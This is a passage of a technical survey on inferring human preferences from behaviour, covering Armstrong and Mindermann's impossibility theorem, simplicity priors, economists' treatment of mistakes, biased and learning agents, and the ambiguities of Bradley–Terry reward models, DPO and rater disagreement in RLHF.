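
They assume that the observer already knows exactly what she would do in every possible situation, so changing her environment, which helped identify the traveller's rewards, teaches this observer nothing new.

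Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to $\pi$. They prove this with the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function.

Such a planner seems absurd, but the observer needs a prior over planners to say so. The probability of the behaviour under a reward function is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

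which has no value until someone supplies $P(p)$. Treating all planners as equally likely doesn't help. Suppose the observer considers $N$ policies and $m$ reward functions. A planner assigns one policy to each reward function, so there are $N^m$ planners, and for each reward function exactly $N^{m-1}$ of them return the observed policy. The behaviour then has probability $1/N$ under every reward function, and the observer's beliefs about her wants stay at the prior. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from what is.

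A machine acting for her under this ignorance could do great harm. Whatever policy $\rho$ it follows, some reward function makes its regret, measured against the best policy for that function, at least half of the largest regret possible:

$$\max_R \text{Reg}(\rho, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \max_{\rho', R} \text{Reg}(\rho', R).$$

To see why, take the worst case on the right, in which a policy $\rho'$ falls short of the best policy by $M$ under some reward function $R'$. If the machine's policy falls short by at least $M/2$ under $R'$, the bound holds. Otherwise, the machine's policy beats $\rho'$ by more than $M/2$. Reversing the sign of every reward then makes the machine's policy worse than $\rho'$ by more than $M/2$, so the bound holds in this case too. For example, with two options and rewards between −1 and 1, the wrong choice can lose 2, and a machine that tosses a coin risks an expected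 loss of 1, which is half as much.

Tom Everitt and colleagues proved this bound in 2017 for machines that receive corrupted reward signals, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to planners. The bound assumes that the machine treats the original reward function and its reverse as equally plausible.

### The forgotten umbrella

A woman leaves for work on a rainy morning without her umbrella. On the way, she waits at the kerb while a bus passes. Most people would say that she wants to stay dry and unhurt, and that she forgot the umbrella.

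Armstrong and Mindermann describe three other pairs, which they call degenerate, that fit any behaviour. In the first, an indifferent planner produces her actions regardless of reward, and her reward is always zero. In the second, a greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. The third negates both parts of the second, so she gets −1 for whatever she does and always takes the action with the lowest reward. Negating both parts of the common-sense reading also gives a pair that fits her behaviour. The table shows what a helper would do if it tried to maximize each reward function.

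| Reading of her behaviour | What she wants | Helper on the rainy morning | Helper at the kerb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common sense | To be dry and unhurt | Hands her the umbrella | Keeps her waiting |
| Indifferent planner | Nothing | Does anything | Does anything |
| Greedy planner | To do whatever she does | Lets her leave it | Keeps her waiting |
| Greedy planner, negated | To do anything else | Hands her the umbrella | Sends her into the road |
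| Common sense, negated | To be wet and hurt | Takes the umbrella away | Sends her into the road |

All five readings predict her behaviour perfectly. In the last one, she is trying to do the opposite of what she wants, and she gets what she wants by accident when she forgets the umbrella.

### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

In most of science, many theories fit the data, and researchers follow Occam's razor by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. One might hope that the common-sense pair has the shortest program and the absurd pairs have long ones.

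But a programmer can turn any fitting pair into a degenerate one with a few extra instructions. Start with the shortest program for any fitting pair $(p, R)$ and add an instruction to apply $p$ to $R$, which gives the policy $\pi$. Then add one of the following:

1. Make a planner that always returns $\pi$, and attach a reward of zero.
2. Make a reward function that gives 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 otherwise, and attach the greedy planner.
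3. Do the same as in 2, then negate both parts.

If these instructions take at most $c$ bits, each degenerate pair is at most $c$ bits longer than the shortest pair that fits.

Negating both the planner and the reward also adds little complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner $p$ by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Applying $-p$ to $-R$ therefore gives $p(R)$, so the pair $(-p, -R)$ fits the behaviour whenever $(p, R)$ does. The lengths of their programs differ by at most $c$ bits.

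These proofs depend on the programming language. In a contrived language that abbreviates the common-sense pair to a single symbol, that pair would be by far the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore define a reasonable language as one in which the operations in their proofs take at most $c$ bits, for a $c$ that seems intuitively small. We have good reason to expect ordinary languages to meet this definition, since the greedy planner needs little more than a loop that finds the largest number. But what makes a language reasonable in general is an open problem.

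The size of $c$ also matters, because the usual simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each additional bit. A pair that is ten bits longer is about 1,000 times less probable, so being within $c$ bits of the shortest pair makes the degenerate pairs serious rivals only if $c$ is very small. The negated pair is harder to dismiss, because "take the lowest" is as short as "take the highest" and a list of penalties is as short as a list of rewards.

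Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length seems to penalize the greedy pair, which has to run the policy once for every available action, but it doesn't penalize the indifferent pair, which only runs the policy. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting the planner alone still allows the greedy pair. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex excludes both pairs, but it still allows a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

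Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that simplicity picks the wrong answer also requires the common-sense pair to be more complex than the degenerate ones, which they only conjecture. Their main argument is that a sensible pair specifies how large the person's mistake is in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. A full account of such a person would have to include how strongly the digits affected her and why they mattered more for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs don't need this detail, because in them she is either never wrong or always equally wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer sensible wants from behaviour despite centuries of trying.

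NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published its three reviews. One reviewer called the failure of simplicity priors the main new contribution but complained that the draft assumed, without argument, that a person's biases are complex even once her policy is known. The same reviewer found the explanation convincing after reading the response to the reviews. Another objected that the paper contained no experiments with people and that existing regularizers perform well enough in practice without recovering the true reward. The second objection is a fair defence of regularizers for imitation, but a helper that is supposed to notice the forgotten umbrella has to infer more about what the person wants than imitation requires.

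### Would the argument also undermine physics?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that the argument may prove too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining laws with initial conditions, much as a planner and a reward function combine to give a policy. Degenerate pairs exist here too, such as an empty void as the initial conditions and a single law that exactly this history happens. A programmer can build this pair from the true laws and conditions with a few extra instructions. If such constructions discredit simplicity as a guide to what people want, they should also discredit it as a guide to physical laws.

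Kokotajlo also pointed out a gap in the case for the conjecture. Even if the common-sense pair is complex, it could still be the simplest way to generate the behaviour. If the woman's brain contains wants and a fallible way of pursuing them, the shortest program for her behaviour might have to describe both. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because a programmer would build them from that program. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs don't rule this out.

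Armstrong answered that physicists only need to predict what happens, which corresponds to learning the policy. Separating wants from rationality is an additional step that even an observer with unlimited data and computing power would still have to take. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also ask what would have happened if things had been different, which requires changing the conditions while keeping the laws fixed. If the only law were that this history happens, it would imply that publishing nuclear launch codes would have changed nothing.

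They also disagreed about how much information the pairs contain. Armstrong compared the pairs to compressed files. He argued that a file that unpacks into both a person's behaviour and a detailed account of her biases should be larger than one that unpacks into her behaviour alone, unless there is a simple way to compute the biases from the behaviour. Kokotajlo replied that this assumed what Armstrong was trying to prove, since the shortest program for her behaviour might already contain her biases. Armstrong accepted this possibility but took the long failure to find a simple method as evidence against it. He added that separating wants from mistakes feels simple to people only because they do it so naturally, but is very hard to write as a program.

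The conjecture therefore remains open, but negation is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Kokotajlo argued that one could add a pair of cancelling changes to any theory in any science. In most sciences they are harmless, because people use the whole theory to make predictions. But a helper discards the planner and maximizes the reward function by itself, so reversing the sign of the reward reverses everything the helper does, even though the predictions stay the same. Kokotajlo himself suspected that simplicity would not be enough. He expected a mature science of the brain to divide behaviour into many components instead of two, and people would then have to argue over which ones a machine should serve.

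An observer could also examine the person's brain. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player with a very strong hand, who has to call or fold against a confident opponent, Bob. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win, and in this situation the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. Suppose she calls. She wanted the money if she estimated her chances from the cards and so expected to win, but she wanted Bob to win if she judged her chances from his confidence and so expected to lose. An observer could tell which from her reasoning, but only by already knowing which parts of her brain represent the cards, Bob and winning.

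Asking the person what she values does not easily solve the problem, because her answers are also behaviour, and the observer has to assume when she is sincere and when she is right about herself. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any method needs normative assumptions, and that people must already share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about who is being irrational.

### Preferences and mistakes in economics

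Economists have a related problem when they measure welfare, even if everyone is perfectly rational. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, consider a person who always shares her money when she can. She may enjoy giving, or she may give only to avoid feeling guilty, in which case she would be happier without the chance to give.

*Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008) sets out the general problem. Let $h(x|X)$ be how happy a person is when she chooses $x$ from the set of options $X$. If she is rational, she chooses the option in $X$ that maximizes $h$. Adding any number $g(X)$ to her happiness with every option in $X$ changes none of her choices, but it can change which set of options leaves her better off. Her behaviour therefore leaves one number undetermined for each set of options, much as it leaves one undetermined for each state in the entropy-regularized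 model.

Letting her choose between sets of options may not settle the matter. If she could decide whether anyone asks her to share, declining to be asked would be a way of not sharing, and it might make her feel just as guilty. Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that happiness with an outcome doesn't depend on what else was available. Kőszegi and Rabin consider this assumption good enough in many cases but point out that no choice can confirm it.

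They also argue that, with modest assumptions, economists can infer a person's preferences and mistakes together. In their example, a woman bets on coin flips. After three heads in a row, she prefers a bet that pays \$85 on heads and \$120 on tails to one that pays \$120 on heads and \$90 on tails. If she values money in proportion to its amount, she must think that tails has a probability of at least 54%. After three tails, she bets on heads in the same way, and with no previous flips she takes whichever bet has the larger total. If economists assume only that she doesn't care about the coin itself, they can infer that she holds the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely.

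Knowing about her mistake helps an observer interpret her other choices. Suppose that after three heads she would rather have four apples on heads and four oranges on tails than five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. An observer who assumes that she understands coins would think she is giving up fruit for nothing. An observer who knows about the fallacy can tell that she is giving up some fruit to get oranges in the case she thinks more likely, so she must prefer oranges.

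Kőszegi and Rabin admit that a rational model can reproduce all of this if we assume that she enjoys betting on tails after heads and on heads after tails. They reject that model because it is odd and gives no guidance about other situations. Hardly anyone would disagree, but the bets themselves fit both accounts.

Other cases are more contentious. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), a chapter by the same economists, describes a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without an anaesthetic and predicts that she will, but asks for one during labour. We should respect her later choice if she had underestimated the pain, but her earlier one if she gave in to a temptation she wanted to resist. Both theories explain her mistaken prediction, so the chapter suggests looking for other behaviour that distinguishes them. It acknowledges that its assumptions may involve value judgements.

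In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck asked participants in a laboratory experiment which principles of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. Participants whose choices conflicted with those principles could reconsider, and many revised their choices to fit. A revision is better evidence of a mistake than a single choice is, but treating the revised choice as correct is still an assumption. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticizes the whole practice of treating departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and trying to reconstruct the preferences behind them.

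### Assuming particular biases

A practical way around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is to allow only a few kinds of planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allow for random errors, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience that divides the value of a reward $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$. Their program starts with a prior over a person's wants, beliefs, impatience and randomness, then infers all four together from the person's route through a small town.

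Suppose a woman's route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. The doughnut is worth 6 to her and is three steps away, and the café is worth 10 and is five steps away. With $k = 1$, the doughnut counts as $6/4 = 1.5$ when she sets off and the café as $10/6 \approx 1.67$, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, with the café still two steps away, the doughnut counts as 6 and the café as only 3.33, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call her naive if she doesn't foresee this and sophisticated if she does, in which case she may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

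With these numbers, the naive journey occurs only if the café is worth between 9 and 18 to her. If it were worth less, she would plan to go to the doughnut shop from the start, and if it were worth more, she would walk past the doughnut shop. She might instead have made the same journey because she wanted a doughnut and didn't know about a nearer shop. In an experiment where participants didn't know how much the traveller knew, 31 people wrote explanations of a journey like this and 40 wrote explanations of a detour around the shop. Both the participants and the program rated mistaken beliefs and simple preferences above temptation, which explains the journey only if her wants fall within a narrow range. When another 120 people learned that the traveller knew the town and had previously preferred the café, they rated temptation as the best explanation.

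In the last experiment, 50 people saw a traveller end up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after a detour. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, and 54% of the participants agreed, though the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so they may have been evenly divided. Without hyperbolic discounting, the program would have inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The experiments also compare the program with onlookers rather than with what a real traveller wanted, so they use the onlookers' normative assumptions as the standard.

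### Learning the biases from data

Listing biases in advance works only if the list includes the right ones. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) instead trained a neural network to act as the planner. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because a person who minimizes the negative of a reward in every task behaves exactly like one who maximizes that reward. They therefore tested two more assumptions. One is that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. The other is that the person's planning is close to optimal, which they built in by first training the network to imitate simulated optimal planners.

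They simulated 12 kinds of person on randomly generated 14-by-14 grids. Six were optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and the other six were the same types with Boltzmann errors added. Each method learned from 8,000 demonstrations. When the observer knew some of the rewards, it used 7,000 of these demonstrations to train the planner. The table shows how much of the greatest possible reward a perfect planner earned by using the inferred rewards, averaged over all 12 kinds.

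| Method | Share of possible reward |
| --- | --- |
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from nothing | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The network that started from nothing recovered almost nothing of what people wanted, yet it was the best at predicting their moves. After the walls of the grids had moved, it correctly predicted 72.4% of the optimal person's moves, compared with 63.6% for the network that started near optimal. Its score for recovering rewards was 2.6% for every kind of person, which suggests that the rewards it inferred hardly depended on whom it had watched, as with an indifferent planner.

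Shah and colleagues were nevertheless lukewarm about learning biases, because a neural network plans only approximately. When they replaced it with an exact model of an optimal planner, the share of reward recovered from an optimal person rose from about 87% to 98.1%. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. Their conclusion holds for people who make no random errors, from whom the exact model recovered at least 87.5% even when they were biased. When people did make random errors, the share fell as low as 8.7%. The exact model's average over all 12 kinds of person was 71.9%, lower than the average for either of the successful learning methods.

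All the people in these tests were simulated, and each used the same planner in every task. As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, real people probably have different biases in different tasks. Someone who is overconfident about driving may be timid about money, and using a planner learned from her driving to infer her values from her investments would then give wrong results.

### People who are still learning

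The planner can also change while the observer is watching. Someone new to films may try several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers best, so her early choices are a poor guide to her tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who sees only her choices, while she also finds out how much she enjoys each one.

They first assume that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that the total enjoyment she misses by not always choosing the best option grows more slowly than the number of choices, so her average loss shrinks to zero. The observer can then find out what she likes best by guessing that it is whatever she chose last time. If every film is worth between 0 and 1, and she misses at most $f(T)$ over $T$ choices, this observer misses at most $1 + f(T)$.

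But the observer can't learn how much she likes anything else. Suppose there are two genres and she always picks thrillers. She has no regret if both genres are worth 0.5 to her, and none if thrillers are worth 1 and the other genre 0. These two reward functions are 0.71 apart, so whatever the observer guesses is at least 0.35 away from one of them. Watching her choose more films doesn't reduce this error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem for no-regret learners in general.

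The observer can do better if the person is a Boltzmann-rational learner, who makes random errors throughout and whose estimates of her own enjoyment converge to the truth. The observer counts how often she has chosen each option and takes logarithms, as if she had been Boltzmann-rational all along. If her total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error shrinks to zero at nearly the same rate as hers. The guarantee is weak for options she rarely chooses. It also assumes the observer knows how random her choices are.

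When her choices affect later situations, the method recovers the values of her actions instead of the rewards. Her behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also fix the sum of the action values in each state. If she is a Boltzmann learner, they leave open whether any method can guarantee an accurate prediction of her eventual policy, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

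Both models assume that experience gradually corrects a person's mistakes. But Evans and colleagues mention people who smoke every day while wishing they could quit. If such a person smoked daily for thirty years, an observer who assumed no regret would conclude that smoking suited them best.

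## Preference comparisons used to train language models

Most companies that train language models assume one simple model of how people choose and infer only what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model, usually a neural network that scores each response, to these choices. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

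Fitting the reward model is an inverse problem. The unknown is the score of every response, the data are the raters' choices, and the forward map is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The model assumes that each response has a fixed strength and that choices reflect these strengths with some noise, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

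$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}.$$

This model is Boltzmann rationality with two options and $\lambda = 1$, so the first option's reward minus the second's equals the logarithm of the odds that the first is chosen. Developers train the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The model treats a whole response as one action with nothing after it, so wrong assumptions about the discount factor or transitions can't cause errors. But all three of Hadamard's conditions can still fail.

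### Choices that no reward function fits

Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two in three prefer A to B, two in three prefer B to C, and two in three prefer C to A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use these proportions to show that no reward function fits. Each majority implies a reward gap of log 2, or 0.69, so the gaps between A and B, B and C, and C and A would add up to 2.08, but for any three numbers these differences add up to zero. The closest fit gives all three responses the same reward and so treats firm disagreement as indifference.

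A single person can also produce a cycle if different qualities decide different comparisons, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward function can reproduce every majority verdict if and only if the verdicts contain no cycle. They also prove that when at least three raters rank the responses at random, under a broad family of distributions, the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows. A language model can produce a huge number of responses, so a cycle somewhere is likely. The theorem doesn't imply that cycles are common among the responses that matter, and real rankings may be more orderly than random ones.

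Matching the exact percentages is harder than matching the majorities. If 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the formula requires 69% to prefer A to C. Any other figure rules out an exact fit, even if the majorities form no cycle.

The network's limits can hide a conflict. If it represents two responses identically, it must give them the same reward and predict an even split. Dong and colleagues separate the total misfit into the information lost this way and the remaining disagreement that no single score can express. A more detailed representation loses less information but exposes more cycles. In principle, the extra detail can't worsen the best possible fit, because a network could ignore it. But in their experiments, which included ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot responses, an intermediate level of detail often fitted best.

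A perfect fit isn't evidence of a preference either. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the Bradley–Terry model always fits if the preferred and rejected responses to each prompt come independently from two separate sources. The reward of a response is then

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)},$$

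where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are its probabilities under the two sources. Suppose a developer takes all the "preferred" responses from a strong language model and all the "rejected" ones from a weak one. If 60% of the strong model's responses open with a greeting, 20% of the weak model's do, and the reward model can detect nothing else, a greeting raises the reward by 1.79. The fit is perfect, although nobody ever expressed a liking for greetings.

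### A free constant for each prompt

Adding the same number to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves the gaps between them unchanged. This is the free number per state from the example of the two towns, with prompts in place of states. The ambiguity is usually harmless, because a language model only has to choose among responses to the same prompt. But if a poem written for one prompt scores 3 and a recipe written for another scores 1, raters didn't necessarily like the poem more.

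The arbitrary constant in each reward model's scores causes trouble when developers combine several models. Suppose one model scores responses A and B at 3 and 2, and another scores them at 10 and 12. A cautious developer who uses the lower score for each response would choose A, by 3 to 2. Subtracting 10 from both of the second model's scores changes none of its predictions, but the lower scores become 0 and 2, so the developer would choose B. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore penalize the square of the sum of the two rewards in each comparison. This pulls the average score for every prompt towards zero, which makes the models comparable. But anyone who used the scores to compare prompts would be assuming that raters found every pair of responses equally good on average.

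Further ambiguity arises if the comparisons don't link the responses. Each comparison can be drawn as an arrow from the loser to the winner. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the classical result is that the data determine the rewards up to a constant if one can get from any response to any other by following the arrows. In RLHF, most responses are unique, and the network has to supply the missing links by treating similar responses alike. The quality of the inferred rewards then depends on which responses the network treats as similar.

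### Near-unanimous votes

In the earlier example, a tiny change in the data reversed the inferred preference of a tea drinker who was almost indifferent. Bradley–Terry rewards are also unstable when raters nearly all agree.

| Share who prefer the first response | Implied gap in reward |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 |
| 100% | Infinite |

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that one response is preferred to another depends on the gap between their rewards. Raising that probability from 50% to 50.9% adds 0.04 to the gap, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. No finite gap gives a probability of 100%.

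Unanimous votes are common because often only a few raters compare each pair. Even if 80% of all raters would prefer one response, three randomly chosen raters will all pick it 51% of the time. When only one rater judges a pair, the vote is always unanimous.

The simplest remedy is Tikhonov regularization, which here means adding $\alpha/2$ times the sum of squared rewards to the misfit. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use this method in *Distributional Preference Learning* and prove that it always gives a single best solution. If the data consist of a single pair on which all raters agree, the gap between the two rewards is 2.1 for $\alpha = 0.1$, 3.9 for $\alpha = 0.01$ and 5.8 for $\alpha = 0.001$. The raters' votes are the same in each case, so the apparent strength of their preference comes from the developer's choice of $\alpha$.

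Stopping training early has a similar effect. Suppose the gap for a unanimous pair starts at zero and widens gradually during training. If the gap is 2.2 when the developer stops, training ten times as long would have brought it to about 4.6, and a hundred times as long to about 6.9. The length of training therefore determines whether the reward model treats the unanimous vote as 90%, 99% or 99.9%.

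The pretrained model that developers start from also acts as a regularizer. Before training on raters' preferences, a reward model has usually learned from a large body of text which responses resemble each other. These similarities determine how it generalizes a preference for one response to others that no rater has seen.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Another regularizer applies after the developers have fitted the rewards. They don't train the language model, or policy, $\pi$, to maximize the reward alone. They also penalize it for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the language model as it was before this stage:

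$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is the exponential choice rule with the reference model's probabilities as the starting point instead of equal probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives response A 10% of the time and B 90%, and 90% of raters prefer A. The trained model then gives A 50% of the time if $\beta = 1$ and 90% of the time if $\beta = 0.5$.

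The penalty limits the damage from a wrong reward, but it doesn't correct the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the penalty also restricts the language model when the reward is right.

### Rewards hidden in a policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, omits the separate reward model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, set out the derivation. Taking logarithms of the best policy gives

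$$r(x,y) - r(x,y') = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}.$$

The free constant for the prompt cancels. Developers substitute the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the language model directly to maximize the probability of the raters' choices.

The policy therefore has an implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, under which it would be the best possible policy. Like the formula $\lambda \log \pi$, this reward restates behaviour as a preference, here using the language model's departures from the reference policy. Every policy has such a reward, whether or not the reward reflects what raters want.

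Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, criticize how DPO handles near-certain preferences. If every recorded rater prefers A to B, the implied reward gap is infinite, and the best policy never gives B, however large the penalty weight $\beta$ is. The penalty therefore has no effect in the cases where a small number of votes may have exaggerated the preference.

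Azar et al. (2023) argue that ordinary RLHF is less vulnerable than DPO to overfitting unanimous votes because its reward model underfits them, assigning a finite reward gap where an exact fit would require an infinite one. Suppose the reference policy chooses response A over response B 10% of the time and every annotator prefers A. With $\beta = 1$, a reward gap of 3.9 makes the trained policy choose A 85% of the time, while an infinite gap would make it always choose A. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this unplanned regularization, though early stopping can partly replace it.

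Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the log odds with the plain probability that a response beats a randomly drawn alternative. Since probabilities never exceed 1, the penalty still constrains the policy when votes are unanimous. If A and B are equally likely to be drawn and everyone prefers A, the best policy gives A about 15% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 94% at $\beta = 0.1$. IPO restores stability by interpreting votes differently. A rise in a response's average win rate from 90% to 100% counts for as much as a rise from 50% to 60%, whereas the Bradley–Terry model treats a unanimous vote as an infinitely strong preference.

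### Reward models that agree on tests and diverge in use

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much the raters' choices leave undetermined. For each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then trained each one five times on the same comparisons, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The models were almost equally accurate on new comparisons of the same kind. The largest models predicted raters' choices between summaries correctly 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

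Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 new responses was best. Training a language model to maximize one of the rewards increased the disagreement, especially when the penalty for diverging from the reference model was weak. The training moved the language model towards unusual responses, about which the comparisons provided little evidence.

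Combining five reward models helped, and helped more when they came from different pretraining runs, but all five shared some errors. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. Agreement between reward models therefore doesn't show that the data determined the answer, because the models may all generalize in the same way where the data leave the answer open.

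*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes a method that needs less computation. The researchers trained ten reward models on the same comparisons and measured uncertainty by the variance of their scores for the same response. All ten shared one frozen pretrained model, so the variance probably misses errors that come from pretraining. It may also include harmless differences in the constant that comparisons leave undetermined. However, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that high accuracy on familiar comparisons doesn't guarantee good results in use, and that neither groups of reward models nor averages of their weights remove every blind spot.

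### Raters who disagree with one another

Developers usually pool the choices of many raters without including the raters' identities in the reward model's input. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences the raters but isn't an input to the reward model. They prove that, with hidden context, a reward fitted to all pairs ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the share of raters who prefer a response to an alternative, averaged over all alternatives.

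Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. A wins by majority rule because 55% prefer it to B and 55% prefer it to C. But B is preferred in a larger average share of comparisons, 72.5% (45% against A and 100% against C), compared with 55% for A. If raters compare all pairs equally often, B's fitted reward is 0.53 higher than A's, and A's is 0.99 higher than C's.

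| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Prediction from the fitted rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Training raises or lowers each reward until the predicted number of wins for each response equals the actual number. When responses are compared against the same alternatives, a higher reward always means more predicted wins, so the response that wins most often must get the highest reward. In this example, the fit reverses the majority's preference between A and B because of votes about C. Whether B is the better choice depends on values and can't be determined from the comparisons.

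*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states that the result holds with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any score to any response. Shirali and colleagues prove that DPO's implicit reward follows the same ranking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that DPO makes the reward implicit but doesn't settle whose preferences count.

The Borda count also depends on which responses the developers show to raters. If A and B are equally common and C makes up less than 10% of the responses shown, A ranks first instead of B, even though the raters' preferences are the same. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions wouldn't reveal the problem. In survey data from 5,101 people about whether they would consider buying an electric car, Shirali and colleagues find that changing how often each answer served as an alternative changed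 which answer ranked first.

Comparisons also reveal little about how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students about college. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, while a few need that information badly. If 80% lose 1 unit of utility from seeing it and 20% gain 20, the average is a gain of 3.2. If the 20% gain only 2, the average is a loss of 0.4. Raters who always choose what they prefer vote 80 to 20 against the information in both cases, so no method can recover the average from their votes. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) extends this result to raters whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry model.

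One approach is to estimate a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on all the data ranked the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A model that estimated distributions, and ranked answers by a score near the bottom of each distribution, did so 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

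But the spread of these distributions is also ambiguous. According to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), comparisons alone don't determine both the average score of each response and how much raters differ about it. For example, doubling every average and every standard deviation doesn't change any predicted choice. The paper proposes also asking how many raters would place a response above each of two fixed standards. Suppose "acceptable" means a score above 0 and "excellent" a score above 1. If scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, and 84% of raters call a response acceptable and 50% call it excellent, its average and standard deviation are both 1. If only 69% call it acceptable and 50% still call it excellent, the standard deviation is 2. This works only if "acceptable" means the same for every response.

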